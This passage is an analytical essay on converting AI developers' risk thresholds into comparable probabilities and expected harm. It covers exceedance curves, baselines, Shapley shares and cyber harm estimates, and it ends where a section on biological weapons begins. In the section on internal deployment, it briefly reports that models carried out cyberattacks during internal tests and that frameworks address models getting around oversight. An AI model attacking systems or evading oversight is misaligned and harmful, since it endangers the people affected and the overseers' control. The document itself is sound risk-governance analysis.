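Even with an agreed size, one firm might report the total harm it expects in a year while another reports the chance of a single large event, and the two can differ greatly. Anterola and colleagues note that the FBI's complaints centre received 859,532 reports of internet crime in 2024, with losses of $16.6 billion. That total is more than 16 times the $1 billion threshold in California's SB 53, but the average complaint was for about $19,000, and the total doesn't show whether any single incident came near the threshold. Anterola and colleagues anchor their own cyber estimates to annual damage and warn that it does not match SB 53's trigger, which concerns property damage from one incident.

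The same problem arises with deaths. Suppose one developer's models create a 1-in-10 yearly chance of a poisoning that kills 100 people, and another's create a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of a pandemic that kills a million. Each has an expected toll of ten deaths a year. But the chance of more than 50 deaths is 10,000 times as high for the poisoning.

If the minimum rises to 1,000 deaths, only the pandemic still counts. So the first developer looks far more dangerous under SB 53's definition, the second looks more dangerous under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and the two look equal when compared by expected deaths.

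An exceedance probability is the chance that harm in a given period is larger than a stated size. An exceedance curve plots that chance for every size, from small incidents on the left to the largest on the right. A few points on the curves for this example are enough to show the difference:

| Yearly chance of more than | Poisoning | Pandemic | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths | 10% | 0.001% | about 10% |
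| 1,000 deaths | 0 | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| 100,000 deaths | 0 | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| Expected deaths a year | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The area under the curve also gives the expected toll. For the poisoning, the area is a rectangle 0.1 high and 100 wide. For the pandemic, it is 0.00001 high and 1,000,000 wide. Both areas equal 10. The curve can't be recovered from the expected toll alone, so a developer that published the curve would give strictly more information.

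Insurers who model hurricanes and earthquakes draw two such curves, one for the largest single event in a year and one for the year's total. If twelve attacks in a year killed ten people each, the total would be 120 deaths, but no single incident would pass 50. Estimating risk under SB 53 therefore requires the single-event curve. It also requires a rule for where an incident ends, because one piece of malware that hits 500 hospitals could count as one incident or 500.

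The best quantity to add across firms is the expected number of incidents a year above each size. These numbers add exactly if no incident appears in two firms' figures. The chance of at least one incident is harder to combine, because it depends on whether the firms' failures coincide. Double counting is possible under SB 53, where the test is whether a model materially contributed to the harm. If an attacker relied on two models, both developers could properly count the whole attack.

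Without a curve, converting from one definition to another means guessing how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger. A common assumption is that the chance of exceeding x deaths is proportional to x raised to some negative power. Suppose a developer reports a 1% yearly chance of more than 50 deaths, and we want the chance of more than 2,000, which is 40 times as many. With a power of −0.5, the answer is about 0.16%. With a power of −1 it is 0.025%, and with a power of −2 it is about 0.0006%. The highest answer is about 250 times the lowest, entirely because of an assumption the developer never stated. Asking every developer for probabilities at four or five fixed death tolls would remove most of this uncertainty.

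### Per model, per year and per decade

A probability also needs a period. If the yearly probability is p and stays constant, with each year independent of the others, the probability over ten years is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. For small risks this is close to ten times p, so one in a million a year becomes one in 100,000 a decade. A yearly chance of 1% becomes 9.6%, and one of 20% becomes 89%, whereas multiplying by ten would give 200%. Conversely, 10% per decade is about 1.05% per year.

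Neither condition is likely to hold for AI. Suppose the risk is 0.1% in the first year and doubles every year. The chance of a catastrophe over the decade is then 72%, but applying the formula to the first year's figure gives 1%.

Years may not be independent either, because much of the uncertainty is about whether a danger exists at all. An assessor might think it equally likely that the yearly risk is 20% or zero. Her average for the coming year is 10%, which the formula would turn into 65% over a decade. But she should convert each possibility to a ten-year risk before averaging. The 20% yearly risk becomes 89% over the decade and the zero risk stays zero, so the average is about 45%.

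Developers make release decisions one model at a time, so risk per model is the figure closest to those decisions, but it is a poor unit for adding because firms release models at different rates. If a firm replaces its model every four months and each model has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe while in service, the firm's yearly risk is about 0.3%. A rival with the same risk per model and one release a year has a yearly risk of 0.1%. Risks per year of service can also be added incorrectly. If three models each have a risk of 0.3% per year of service, but each is in service for only a third of the year, adding the three figures gives 0.9%, when the combined risk for that year is about 0.3%.

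It isn't clear what counts as a model. Between 7 October and 5 November 2026, OpenAI published an update on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, an addendum to Astra's system card for GPT-6.1 Terra, and an announcement of GPT-6 Cyber, according to the newsroom listing in its *Safety*. An estimator could count these as four models or as variants of fewer. Counting OpenAI's assessments would not give the number of its models either, because the company applies its Preparedness Framework to deployments, which can include an old model under new conditions, such as when the company lets customers fine-tune it or releases its weights. Versions that OpenAI distils or fine-tunes from a model below the High threshold ordinarily need no further safeguards.

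The most useful unit is probably a yearly rate of risk from everything a firm is running on a stated date. The firm would update the rate whenever its models or safeguards changed substantially. If the rate was 0.2% a year for six months and 0.6% for the next six, the risk for that year was about 0.4%, however many models the firm replaced. Anthropic's Risk Reports are already close to this format because they assess the overall risk from its models at the time of publication. Anthropic would need to add a probability and the period it covers, but it wouldn't need a new procedure.

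Some harm occurs long after the model use that led to it. A person might learn a technique from a model in 2026 and carry out an attack in 2028, after the developer has withdrawn the model. An estimator has to count such harm in either the year of use or the year of harm, and do the same for every firm. The year of use seems better for judging developers, because it matches the risk to the safeguards in place at the time. For models with downloadable weights, the period of use has no clear end, because nobody can withdraw the copies.

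### Models that never leave the company

A developer can use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. During internal use, employees give it access to code, servers and research that no customer would have. If the model behaves dangerously, or a thief copies it, people outside the company may suffer the harm, so a total of the risk to society has to include internal use.

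Developers include some internal deployment. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers significant agents deployed only internally if they substantially advance the frontier of capability. For a model at the High level in cybersecurity, it requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework includes internal deployment only "in some cases", for risks from models getting around oversight. Probabilities based on the two documents could therefore differ even if both used the same size of catastrophe.

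Leaving out internal use could omit most of the risk from misalignment. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic claims that catastrophic harm from external use is unlikely compared with harm from internal use, at least for known misalignment and misalignment that depends on context. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic made heavy internal use of Model 2, the unreleased system that outscored Mythos 5. Anthropic also raised one of its risk ratings in the Risk Report, citing incidents in which three of its models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests.

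A risk report can cover a risk that no binding rule addresses. According to thezvi, Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's policy positions, complains that the company's compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployments. An estimator can still include the risk from these deployments, but has less reason to assume that safeguards will stay in place.

Internal use can also lead to double counting. If a model speeds up AI research, part of its risk is that more dangerous successors arrive sooner. An estimator might count the harm those successors could do as part of the current model's risk this year, then count it again when the successors go into use. Assigning the harm to either the current model or its successors is defensible, but the total should include it only once.

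### Compared with which world

Companies measure added risk against different baselines in their frameworks, and sometimes a single company uses more than one. In the table below, the baselines for OpenAI and DeepMind come from their 2025 frameworks, and the others come from the Frontier Model Forum's June 2025 survey.

| Developer and area | Compared with |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology (High) | tools available in 2021 |
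| OpenAI, automated AI research (High) | its own researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity | no baseline stated |
| Google DeepMind, cybersecurity | a world without generative AI |
| Anthropic, before safeguards | 2023 |
| Microsoft | tools available now, including open-weights models |
| Meta | existing tools, including other frontier models |
| Amazon | existing tools and public research |

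The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes fixed historical baselines from marginal ones, which move as other models come out, and sees problems with both. A company that keeps to a fixed baseline may fall behind less careful rivals, and the comparison ignores changes in the world that have nothing to do with AI. A marginal baseline allows what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which small increases from successive models accumulate. If a rule allowed any release that raised the yearly probability of an attack by no more than 0.1 percentage points, ten releases could raise it by 1 percentage point without breaking the rule.

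California's SB 53 also sets a baseline. It excludes information that people could already get in much the same form from a public source other than a foundation model, the broad class of AI models that includes chatbots. A developer therefore can't argue that its chatbot's answers add nothing because a rival's chatbot already gives them.

OpenAI considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it decides whether its safeguards are sufficient. It may also relax its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it must rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic had a similar clause in the policy it replaced in 2026.

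The last of OpenAI's conditions stops two careful companies from using each other as an excuse to relax their safeguards, because each would have to stay stricter than the other. But both could still relax their safeguards towards the level of a third company that has almost none, and each could then correctly find that its own change made little difference.

Google DeepMind has reserved the right to lower its security level for a model that is not meaningfully different from other widely available models, if those models have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks. A record without demonstrated harm is weak evidence about rare catastrophes, because a model that creates a 1% chance of disaster each year would still have a 99% chance of causing none in a given year.

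### Why marginal risks do not add

Suppose the yearly probability of a certain attack depends on which of two models, A and B, people can use:

| Models available | Yearly probability |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1.0% |
| A only | 1.5% |
| B only | 1.5% |
| Both | 1.6% |

Each model adds 0.5 percentage points compared with a world without AI, and the two contributions sum to 1.0. Each adds 0.1 compared with a world that already has the rival's model, and the sum is 0.2. Together, the two models add 0.6 points compared with a world without AI.

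The models are close substitutes, so most attackers whom A could help could get the same help from B. Those attackers account for 0.4 points of the increase. Measuring each model against a world without AI counts the 0.4 points twice, and measuring each against a world that already has the other model doesn't count them at all. The gap between the two totals widens with more companies. If twenty companies had interchangeable models, any one of which raised the probability by 0.5 points, the true increase would be 0.5 points, but the first method would give a total of ten points and the second would give zero.

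The errors reverse when models complement each other. Suppose neither model helps on its own, because A refuses one half of the task and B refuses the other. An attacker who uses both raises the probability from 1.0% to 1.6%. Each developer can report that its model adds nothing compared with a world without AI, but each model adds 0.6 points if the other is already available, for a total of 1.2. An estimator therefore can't treat either method as a reliable upper or lower limit without knowing how people combine models.

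Even for one model, the choice of baseline can matter more than the quality of the estimate. If the yearly probability with 2021's tools was 0.8%, B adds 0.7 percentage points by OpenAI's biological standard, 0.5 compared with today's world without AI, and 0.1 compared with a world that has A. All three figures are correct, but converting between them requires the probability in each baseline world, so a developer should publish those probabilities along with the difference.

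Marginal risks do add up if the estimator takes the models in order of release and compares each with the world just before it. If A came first, it added 0.5 points and B then added 0.1, for a total of 0.6. This works for any number of models, whether they are substitutes or complements. But the order greatly affects each firm's share, since B would have been assigned the 0.5 points if its developer had released it a week earlier. The order also becomes hard to define when firms replace their models every few months, because each new model removes an old one from the list.

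An estimator can find the 0.6-point total without assigning shares by comparing the world with all the models to the world with none. Shares matter when a regulator wants to divide a limit on total risk among companies or charge them for the risk they create.

### Dividing the total between firms

One way to assign shares without depending on the order comes from the economist Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. The Shapley value is a participant's average contribution over every order in which the participants could arrive. With two models there are two orders. Model A adds 0.5 points if it arrives first and 0.1 if it arrives second, so its share is

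½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.3

Model B's share is also 0.3 points, and the two shares add up to the true increase of 0.6 points. Shapley shares always sum to the total, and they also reflect differences between models. If B alone raised the probability only to 1.2%, with the other figures unchanged, A's share would be 0.45 points and B's would be 0.15.

The calculation is difficult because it needs the probability of an attack for every possible combination of available models. Two models have four combinations. Even if each company's models are treated as a single bundle, the twelve companies with published frameworks have 4,096 combinations, and twenty companies have more than a million. Only one of these combinations actually exists, and nobody can observe the probability of a rare catastrophe even for that one.

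The calculation is simpler if we assume that attackers always use the most helpful model they can get. The risk then depends only on the strongest model in each combination, and one number per company is enough. Suppose B alone would add 0.2 points, A alone 0.5, and the two together also 0.5. The companies split the first 0.2 equally, because either model could have provided it, and A's developer takes the remaining 0.3. A's developer therefore has a share of 0.4, and B's has 0.1. The assumption fails if attackers combine models, or if they choose the model with the weakest safeguards over the most capable one.

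The result also depends on whether developers or models count as the participants. If A and B are perfect substitutes and their developers are the participants, each developer gets half the risk. If models are the participants and A's developer releases a second, identical model, that developer's share rises to two-thirds, although the total risk has not changed. Since developers often release several versions of a model, it makes more sense to assign shares to developers than to models.

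A company's Shapley share does not measure how much the risk would fall if that company withdrew. In the original example, A's share is 0.3 percentage points, but removing A would reduce the yearly probability by only 0.1 points, from 1.6% to 1.5%, because most attackers would switch to B. A regulator needs the 0.1-point figure to decide whether to block one release, and the combined 0.6-point figure to decide how to limit the whole industry.

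## From a cyber capability threshold to expected harm

Researchers have taken the conversion further for cyberattacks than for the other dangers in the frameworks. Criminals attack computer systems every day, so police reports and victim surveys give some idea of how much harm happens without AI. Evaluators can also run a model against a simulated network and count how often it completes an attack.

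### The thresholds to convert

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model is High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". A model could do so by carrying out whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities automatically. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 has one cyber threshold, which a model reaches if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic wrote that advanced cyber capabilities could pose serious risks, but that the threshold and the safeguards were "not clear at present". Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the category, leaving Anthropic without a cyber threshold.

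Anterola and colleagues compare these texts and conclude that OpenAI's High threshold and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same harm. But OpenAI defines its threshold by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind defines its threshold by what would happen as a result. A model could therefore reach High without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. OpenAI's Critical level had no equivalent at the other two companies.

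The comparison holds only for these versions, which Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since replaced and OpenAI has begun to rewrite.

Google DeepMind's wording already refers to expected harm, but it doesn't quantify "severe". To put OpenAI's High threshold on the same scale, someone has to estimate how much harm a model with those abilities would add in a year.

### From a test score to a sum of money

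Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a six-step method for making such estimates. They did this work at SaferAI, the organisation that scored the companies' frameworks. They multiply three numbers for each kind of attack, or pathway, and the total is the sum over pathways:

expected harm per year = Σ (attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success)

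For crimes, expected harm can be estimated as the product of four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 criminal groups each try a certain attack 50 times a year, that 5% of attempts succeed, and that each success costs the victim $400,000. The expected harm is $200 million a year. If an AI model raises the number of groups and the attempts per group by 20% each, the success rate from 5% to 7%, and the damage by 10%, the expected harm rises to about $444 million. Errors multiply too, so if all four factors were estimated at twice their true values, the total would be 16 times its true value.

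Murray and colleagues begin by choosing attack scenarios. They define each scenario by its attacker, victim and type of attack, which gives 560 possible combinations. They drop the implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded defence targets, and favour attacks that have been common in the past. They admit that favouring common attacks biases the selection against new kinds of attack that AI might make possible, but think this acceptable for a forecast of about twelve months.

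The second step is to build a risk model for each scenario. Most of the work goes into estimating the probability that an attack succeeds. The risk model divides the attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers try to achieve. An attack succeeds only if every stage does, so the risk model multiplies the stages' probabilities, each conditional on success in the stage before. If an attack has five stages and each succeeds 60% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 8% of the time. An AI model that raised one stage to 90% would raise the attack's success rate to about 12%, while one that raised all five to 80% would raise it to about 33%. A test that covers a single stage can therefore be a poor guide to how much an AI model raises the success rate of the whole attack.

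Finer divisions make each question easier to answer, but experts may each have a different attack in mind, so the product of their estimates may not match any real attack. The method also leaves out some links between factors. For example, better odds of success should attract more attackers, but the SaferAI team estimates the odds of success and the number of attackers separately.

In the third step, Murray and colleagues estimate the baseline, a world in which attackers make no significant use of AI. The data come from law enforcement, security companies and past cases, and an expert reviews each model. To find out whether a reviewer would notice errors, the team secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities that one cybersecurity expert was checking, along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. The test was small but a good idea, and few people who build risk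 models seem to try it.

Next they choose key risk indicators. They prefer benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, to trials with human participants, because anyone can run a benchmark cheaply on each new model. For cyber they use Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities. They rank the tasks by difficulty, using the time the fastest human team took to rank those in Cybench.

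The fifth step connects the indicator to the risk. Experts suppose that a benchmark task is the hardest one a certain model can reliably solve. They then estimate what the success rate of this stage, or the number of attackers, would be if attackers had full access to that model. They do this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, each time giving low, central and high values and stating how confident they are that the true value lies within that range.

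The result works like a lookup table that gives a value for each factor based on a new model's test score. But the companies don't define their thresholds by Cybench scores, so anyone converting OpenAI's High this way would first have to make another judgement, about which tasks a model at High could solve.

SaferAI first tried the approach on a smaller scale, in a study that used expert elicitation to map Cybench tasks to a single risk factor. Extending it to a full risk model takes far more of the experts' time, up to a month of part-time work for one scenario.

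The last step combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each factor from the range an expert gave, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. Each draw uses only one expert's answers, which can change the result substantially. Suppose one expert thinks AI will double all four factors and another thinks it will change none of them. Their totals are 16 times and 1 times the baseline, which average 8.5. Averaging their answers factor by factor would give 1.5⁴, or about 5, and would hide how much they disagree.

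The spread of results in Murray and colleagues' simulation reflects only the experts' uncertainty about average annual harm, not the variation from year to year. The simulation therefore doesn't produce an exceedance probability, although they present the method as a way to support claims such as an X% probability of more than $Y in annual damage. Suppose everyone agrees that an attack happens once a century on average and causes $10 billion in damage. Its expected harm is $100 million a year, so the simulation would give no chance that the expected harm exceeds $1 billion. Yet the chance of losing more than $1 billion in a given year is about 1%. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they probably underestimate risks dominated by rare, very large losses, and recommend modelling these separately.

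### Nine kinds of attack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It used human experts for one of them, ransomware attacks on small companies, in which the attacker locks the victim's files until the victim pays. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert had to produce 50 sets of estimates, one for each of five tasks for each of ten factors, and then revise them after an online workshop.

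For the other eight scenarios, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced the experts. It answered as five invented specialists with different backgrounds, and one human expert looked through the answers for implausible values.

The nine human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the tasks got harder, so the largest disagreements concern the most capable models. These patterns may arise partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a quantity has no upper limit. One expert estimated that AI would reduce a factor to a third of its baseline value, apparently after overlooking the baseline. Another gave the same answer for all five tasks on one factor.

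Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as they arguably should. The correlation between distance and width was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another, with a mean of 0.38. Some experts were probably much too confident, or not confident enough, and the simulation uses all their ranges without adjustment.

On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were as much as 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together compounded these differences, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated one. The team concludes that the results for the other eight scenarios may be systematically too low.

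With the best AI available in October 2025, expected harm was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and it was higher still with a hypothetical model that could solve every benchmark task. In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the risk. Murray and colleagues attribute this to the simulated experts, who thought that current AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers and tended to give narrower, more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline.

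A narrower range can lower the estimated risk by accident. Suppose that, in the baseline, an attack usually costs $1 million but costs $100 million one time in 20, for an average of about $6 million. A simulated expert who gives a range of $1 million to $3 million cuts the average to about $2 million, even though the expert thinks AI makes attacks worse.

The causes of the increases differed across the nine scenarios. In some, AI mainly helped attacks succeed, and in others it mainly increased the number of attackers or the damage. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, attributes the differences to new capabilities in some scenarios and to higher throughput or lower barriers to entry in others. This is a reason to be wary of thresholds based only on whether a model can carry out a difficult attack, because a model could do a lot of harm by making easy attacks more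 common. OpenAI's High threshold refers to scaling, so it covers at least part of this risk.

Adding up the harm estimates from the nine scenarios would not give the total harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks. The team kept each scenario narrow so that experts could estimate it, and covering a larger share of cybercrime would take many more models. They also assume that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI, and they leave out any response by defenders. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and describe the results as an illustration for others to criticise.

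The best model solved 55% of Cybench in October 2025 and about 93% by July 2026. Anterola and colleagues rejected Cybench as an indicator because it could no longer distinguish between leading models. BountyBench was still difficult, with no model solving more than five of 47 tasks on the first attempt. Whenever a benchmark becomes too easy, someone has to choose another and put the questions to the experts again.

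### From $500 billion to an extra $67.9 billion

Anterola and colleagues want common minimum thresholds that an auditor could apply to every company. To compare the companies' cyber thresholds, they use the same formula but start with an estimate of all the harm from cybercrime in the world. They divide that harm among ten kinds of attack and estimate how much a given AI model would add to each.

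The starting figure for the cost of cybercrime without AI is $500 billion a year, from Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026). They reviewed 27 earlier estimates and combined a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals, and global spending on cybersecurity. Their 90% confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate includes companies' spending on defence but excludes losses from stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations. It is about 30 times the losses reported to the FBI in 2024, which cover only crimes that people report to its complaints centre.

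They consider Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, and suppose that anyone could use it through a public interface. The table shows their figures, with the four most sophisticated kinds of attack combined.

| Kind of attack | Harm without AI | Extra attempts | Success rate without AI | Success rate of extra attempts | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account theft | $80 billion | 20% | 10% | 12% | $19.2 billion |
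| Simple malware | $40 billion | 15% | 10% | 12% | $7.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | $85 billion | 15% | 17% | 20% | $15.0 billion |
| Ransomware, small firms | $55 billion | 10% | 20% | 30% | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware, large firms | $100 billion | 10% | 50% | 60% | $12.0 billion |
| Data theft, large firms | $50 billion | 10% | 50% | 60% | $6.0 billion |
| Four most sophisticated kinds | $90 billion | 2–5% | 10–20% | 1% or less | $0.25 billion |
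| Total | $500 billion | | | | $67.9 billion |

The phishing row is based on an assumed 80 million attempts a year without AI, of which 10% succeed at a cost of $10,000 each, for a total of $80 billion. AI is assumed to add 20% more attempts, or 16 million, of which 12% succeed at the same cost. This adds $19.2 billion.

The first four rows, mostly low-skill crime, account for $49.65 billion of the added harm, or 73%. The expert-level intrusions that the companies' thresholds describe contribute much less. For the most sophisticated attacks, Anterola and colleagues assume that AI mainly attracts less skilled people, who nearly always fail.

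The table's estimates apply the higher success rates only to the extra attempts. Existing criminals could use the same model, and if their success rates rose to the same levels in the first six rows, the added harm would be about $164 billion instead of $67.9 billion. The formula can include this effect because it compares all attacks with AI to all attacks without it. The assumption that existing attempts would not succeed more often affects the result more than most of the numbers in the table.

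### Measured inputs and assumed ones

Only the $500 billion and the 60% success rate for attacks on large firms have a source outside the paper. The 60% comes from a simulation in which Mythos Preview completed six of ten runs. In their appendix, Anterola and colleagues say the other inputs are their own priors, meaning assumptions chosen to illustrate the method. These include the division of the $500 billion among kinds of attack, the extra attempts, and the other success rates. The large share of low-skill crime therefore follows from how they set up the table and is not a finding.

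The rows were chosen to add up to $500 billion, so the numbers of attacks they imply should be checked. Without AI, the table implies about 70 successful attacks a year through suppliers or online services costing $500 million each, six disruptions of critical infrastructure at $3 billion each, and slightly more than one national-scale attack at $10 billion. These numbers look too high, because attacks known to have cost billions are rare. Lowering these rows would mean raising others to keep the total, which would probably shift even more of the harm to common crime.

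The 60% is a success rate measured in a simulation, and a real company's network may be easier or harder to attack. Anterola and colleagues also estimate the same probability by multiplying the figures for each stage in SaferAI's ransomware model. They get 8.4%, about a seventh as much, and leave the difference as an open question. Using 8.4% in the two rows for large firms would lower the total from $67.9 billion to about $52 billion.

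Ten runs are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Six successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%, which would put the total between roughly $58 billion and $76 billion. An earlier evaluation of the same model had three successes in ten, which would give a total of $58.9 billion.

Uncertainty about the baseline has a bigger effect. The added harm is always 13.6% of the baseline, so a baseline interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion gives added harm of $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion. This isn't a 90% interval for the added harm, because it leaves out the uncertainty in every other number in the table. Anterola and colleagues did not run the simulation that is the final step of the SaferAI method.

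Their only strong claim is that public access to such a model would add more than $1 billion of harm a year. Their estimate would have to be almost 70 times too high for this to be false, so the claim looks fairly safe for the harm attackers would do, before counting any benefit to defenders. But it is a weak test of a capability threshold. If the model had failed every run of the simulated attack, their total would still have been $49.9 billion, because they leave the other rows unchanged. A limit of $1 billion a year would therefore rule out public access to models on both sides of the threshold.

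Putting a number on Google DeepMind's phrase "severe scale" raises the same difficulty. Every model in the calculation exceeds a limit of $1 billion a year, and none exceeds $100 billion a year. The limit would have to be just above $49.9 billion to separate models that can complete the simulated attack from those that can't, and nobody has proposed such a limit.

### Defenders use AI too

The $67.9 billion figure leaves out any benefit from defensive AI, which can help companies find and repair vulnerabilities, filter fraudulent emails and respond to attacks faster. Anterola and colleagues expect this benefit to matter most against common crime, where they judge that defensive AI is already mature, although they cite no measurement. Common crime also accounts for most of the added harm they estimate.

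They therefore tested how the total would change if defensive AI prevented part of the added harm from the four low-skill rows:

| Share of that added harm prevented | Total added harm |
|---|---|
| 0% | $67.9 billion |
| 25% | $55.5 billion |
| 50% | $43.1 billion |
| 75% | $30.7 billion |
| 100% | $18.25 billion |

Even the last figure is far above $1 billion, and they conclude that their result for public access survives.

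The test is too narrow to support that conclusion for net harm. It counts defensive AI only against the crime that AI adds, but a better email filter also stops scams that people write without AI. The four low-skill rows contain $260 billion of harm in the baseline. If defensive AI prevented 26% of that, it would offset all the harm the model adds in the whole table. There is no evidence here that it would prevent that much, and attackers may adopt AI faster than defenders do, as SaferAI's team expects. But neither group has estimated how much of the baseline harm defensive AI would prevent, and the sign of the net effect depends on that amount.

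The table could also underestimate the number of extra attempts, because it expresses them as a percentage of what human criminals already do. A model that could run attacks entirely on its own might let one person launch thousands of times as many, and attacks would then be limited by computing power rather than the number of criminals.

### GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview in April 2026

The 60% comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Folkerts and colleagues described the simulation in 2026, and Britain's AI Security Institute has used it to evaluate successive models. GPT-4o, from 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, although with a tenth of later models' computing budget. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, averaged 16 steps but didn't complete the whole attack in any of its ten runs. In April, two models became the first to complete it, Mythos Preview in six of ten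 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two of ten.

OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards, started a trusted-access programme, and published the test results in the model's system card. Mythos Preview did better on the same test, and Anterola and colleagues judge that it met OpenAI's definition of High. But Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no cyber threshold, so it did not require precautions in response to this capability, though Anthropic could still take them voluntarily. An estimate of cyber risk based only on the thresholds each company had declared crossed would therefore have included GPT-5.5 and omitted Mythos Preview, despite its higher score.

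The calculation gives an added expected harm of $55.9 billion a year for GPT-5.5 and $67.9 billion for Mythos Preview. That gap is much smaller than the difference between a declared threshold and none would suggest, and it may be due to chance. If the two models were equally capable, a gap as large as six against two would still appear in about one comparison in six, and both models averaged 22 steps. Adding the two figures to get $123.8 billion would count some harm twice, because many of the same criminals could use either model for the same attacks.

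To prevent such mismatches, Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold shared by all companies, under which any model that completes the full simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero would trigger stronger safeguards. Both April models would have met this threshold. They fix the computing budget because models get further with more computing, and the improvement shows no sign of levelling off. They see this as the lowest of several thresholds, with higher ones for finding vulnerabilities independently and for breaking into well-defended targets.

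The rule needs a better definition of "distinguishable from zero". It requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, so that one lucky run doesn't trigger safeguards. But with the specified interval, the lower end is above zero as soon as a model succeeds once, so the requirement adds nothing. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would trigger safeguards in about 40% of ten-run tests and more than 99% of hundred-run tests. The rule requires testers to fix the number of runs in advance but doesn't specify how many, and that choice would largely determine the outcome for models near the threshold.

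They also say that the minimum would stand even if the dollar figures changed, because it rests on models having become able to complete the attack at all. That makes the minimum easier to defend, but it means that the calculation of harm didn't set the threshold. A regulator who wanted to know how much harm the threshold permits would still have to rely on the assumed numbers in the table.

OpenAI has since declared Astra to be above its Critical threshold. That threshold concerns attacks on well-defended systems, which belong mostly in the table's last row, where Anterola and colleagues estimated that Mythos Preview would have almost no effect. Their figures imply that it would cause one additional attack costing $3 billion or more about every 380 years. The row would need new estimates for a model that could carry out such attacks unaided. If such a model led to 10% more attempts, and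 attackers succeeded as often as they do now, the added harm in the row would be $9 billion a year instead of $0.25 billion, and the additional multibillion-dollar attacks would occur more often than once every two years.

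## Biological weapons and loss of control, where outcome data are missing

The formula for cyberattacks, which multiplies attempts per year by the probability of success and the harm per success, also applies in principle to biological weapons. Anterola and colleagues state it with harm measured in casualties, but they give no numbers for attempts or harm. For cybercrime, they could start from victim surveys and from models' success rates in a simulated network. In biology, they consider the base rate of successful sophisticated attacks in the modern era to be effectively zero. No one has observed an attacker complete every stage, and the death toll is hypothetical, so an estimator has to rely on judgment for all three terms.

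A long period without an attack only loosely limits how high the risk could be. Suppose, for illustration, that fifty years have passed without a deliberately caused epidemic. At the usual 95% confidence level, that record is compatible with any constant yearly probability up to about 6%. Fifty such years would have a 47% chance if the true yearly probability were 1.5%, and a 98% chance if it were 0.03%. The record is therefore only about twice as likely under the lower figure, although the higher one is fifty times as large. Anterola and colleagues conclude that experts can refine their estimates and give ranges for them, but that nobody can check the estimates against attacks that have never happened.

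### Similar thresholds, no agreed size

Differences in how developers word their thresholds are a smaller obstacle. Anthropic's lower biological threshold concerns significant help to people with a basic technical background. OpenAI's High level concerns "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices (people with a basic relevant technical background) to create known biological or chemical threats. Google DeepMind refers to actors with low to medium resources, which Anterola and colleagues take to imply a similar level of expertise. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) found slight variations on the same threshold in the frameworks of six member companies.

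None of the six defines how much help is "significant", "meaningful" or "material". The Forum acknowledges that each developer has to use its own judgement, and suggests that the industry agree on a meaning. These judgements could differ greatly. Suppose that one novice in 1,000 could make a certain pathogen without AI. A company that considers a doubling significant would act when a model raised this to two in 1,000. A company that waits for an increase of ten percentage points would act at 101 in 1,000, when the model had enabled 100 additional novices in every 1,000 instead of one.

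Tiers with the same name don't cover the same capabilities either. In May 2025, Microsoft's High tier included help to people with a general science education, and its Critical tier included help to low-skilled people. OpenAI's Critical tier concerned experts and fully automated work. Amazon required that a non-expert be able to produce and deploy a weapon "reliably", a condition that OpenAI's wording lacks.

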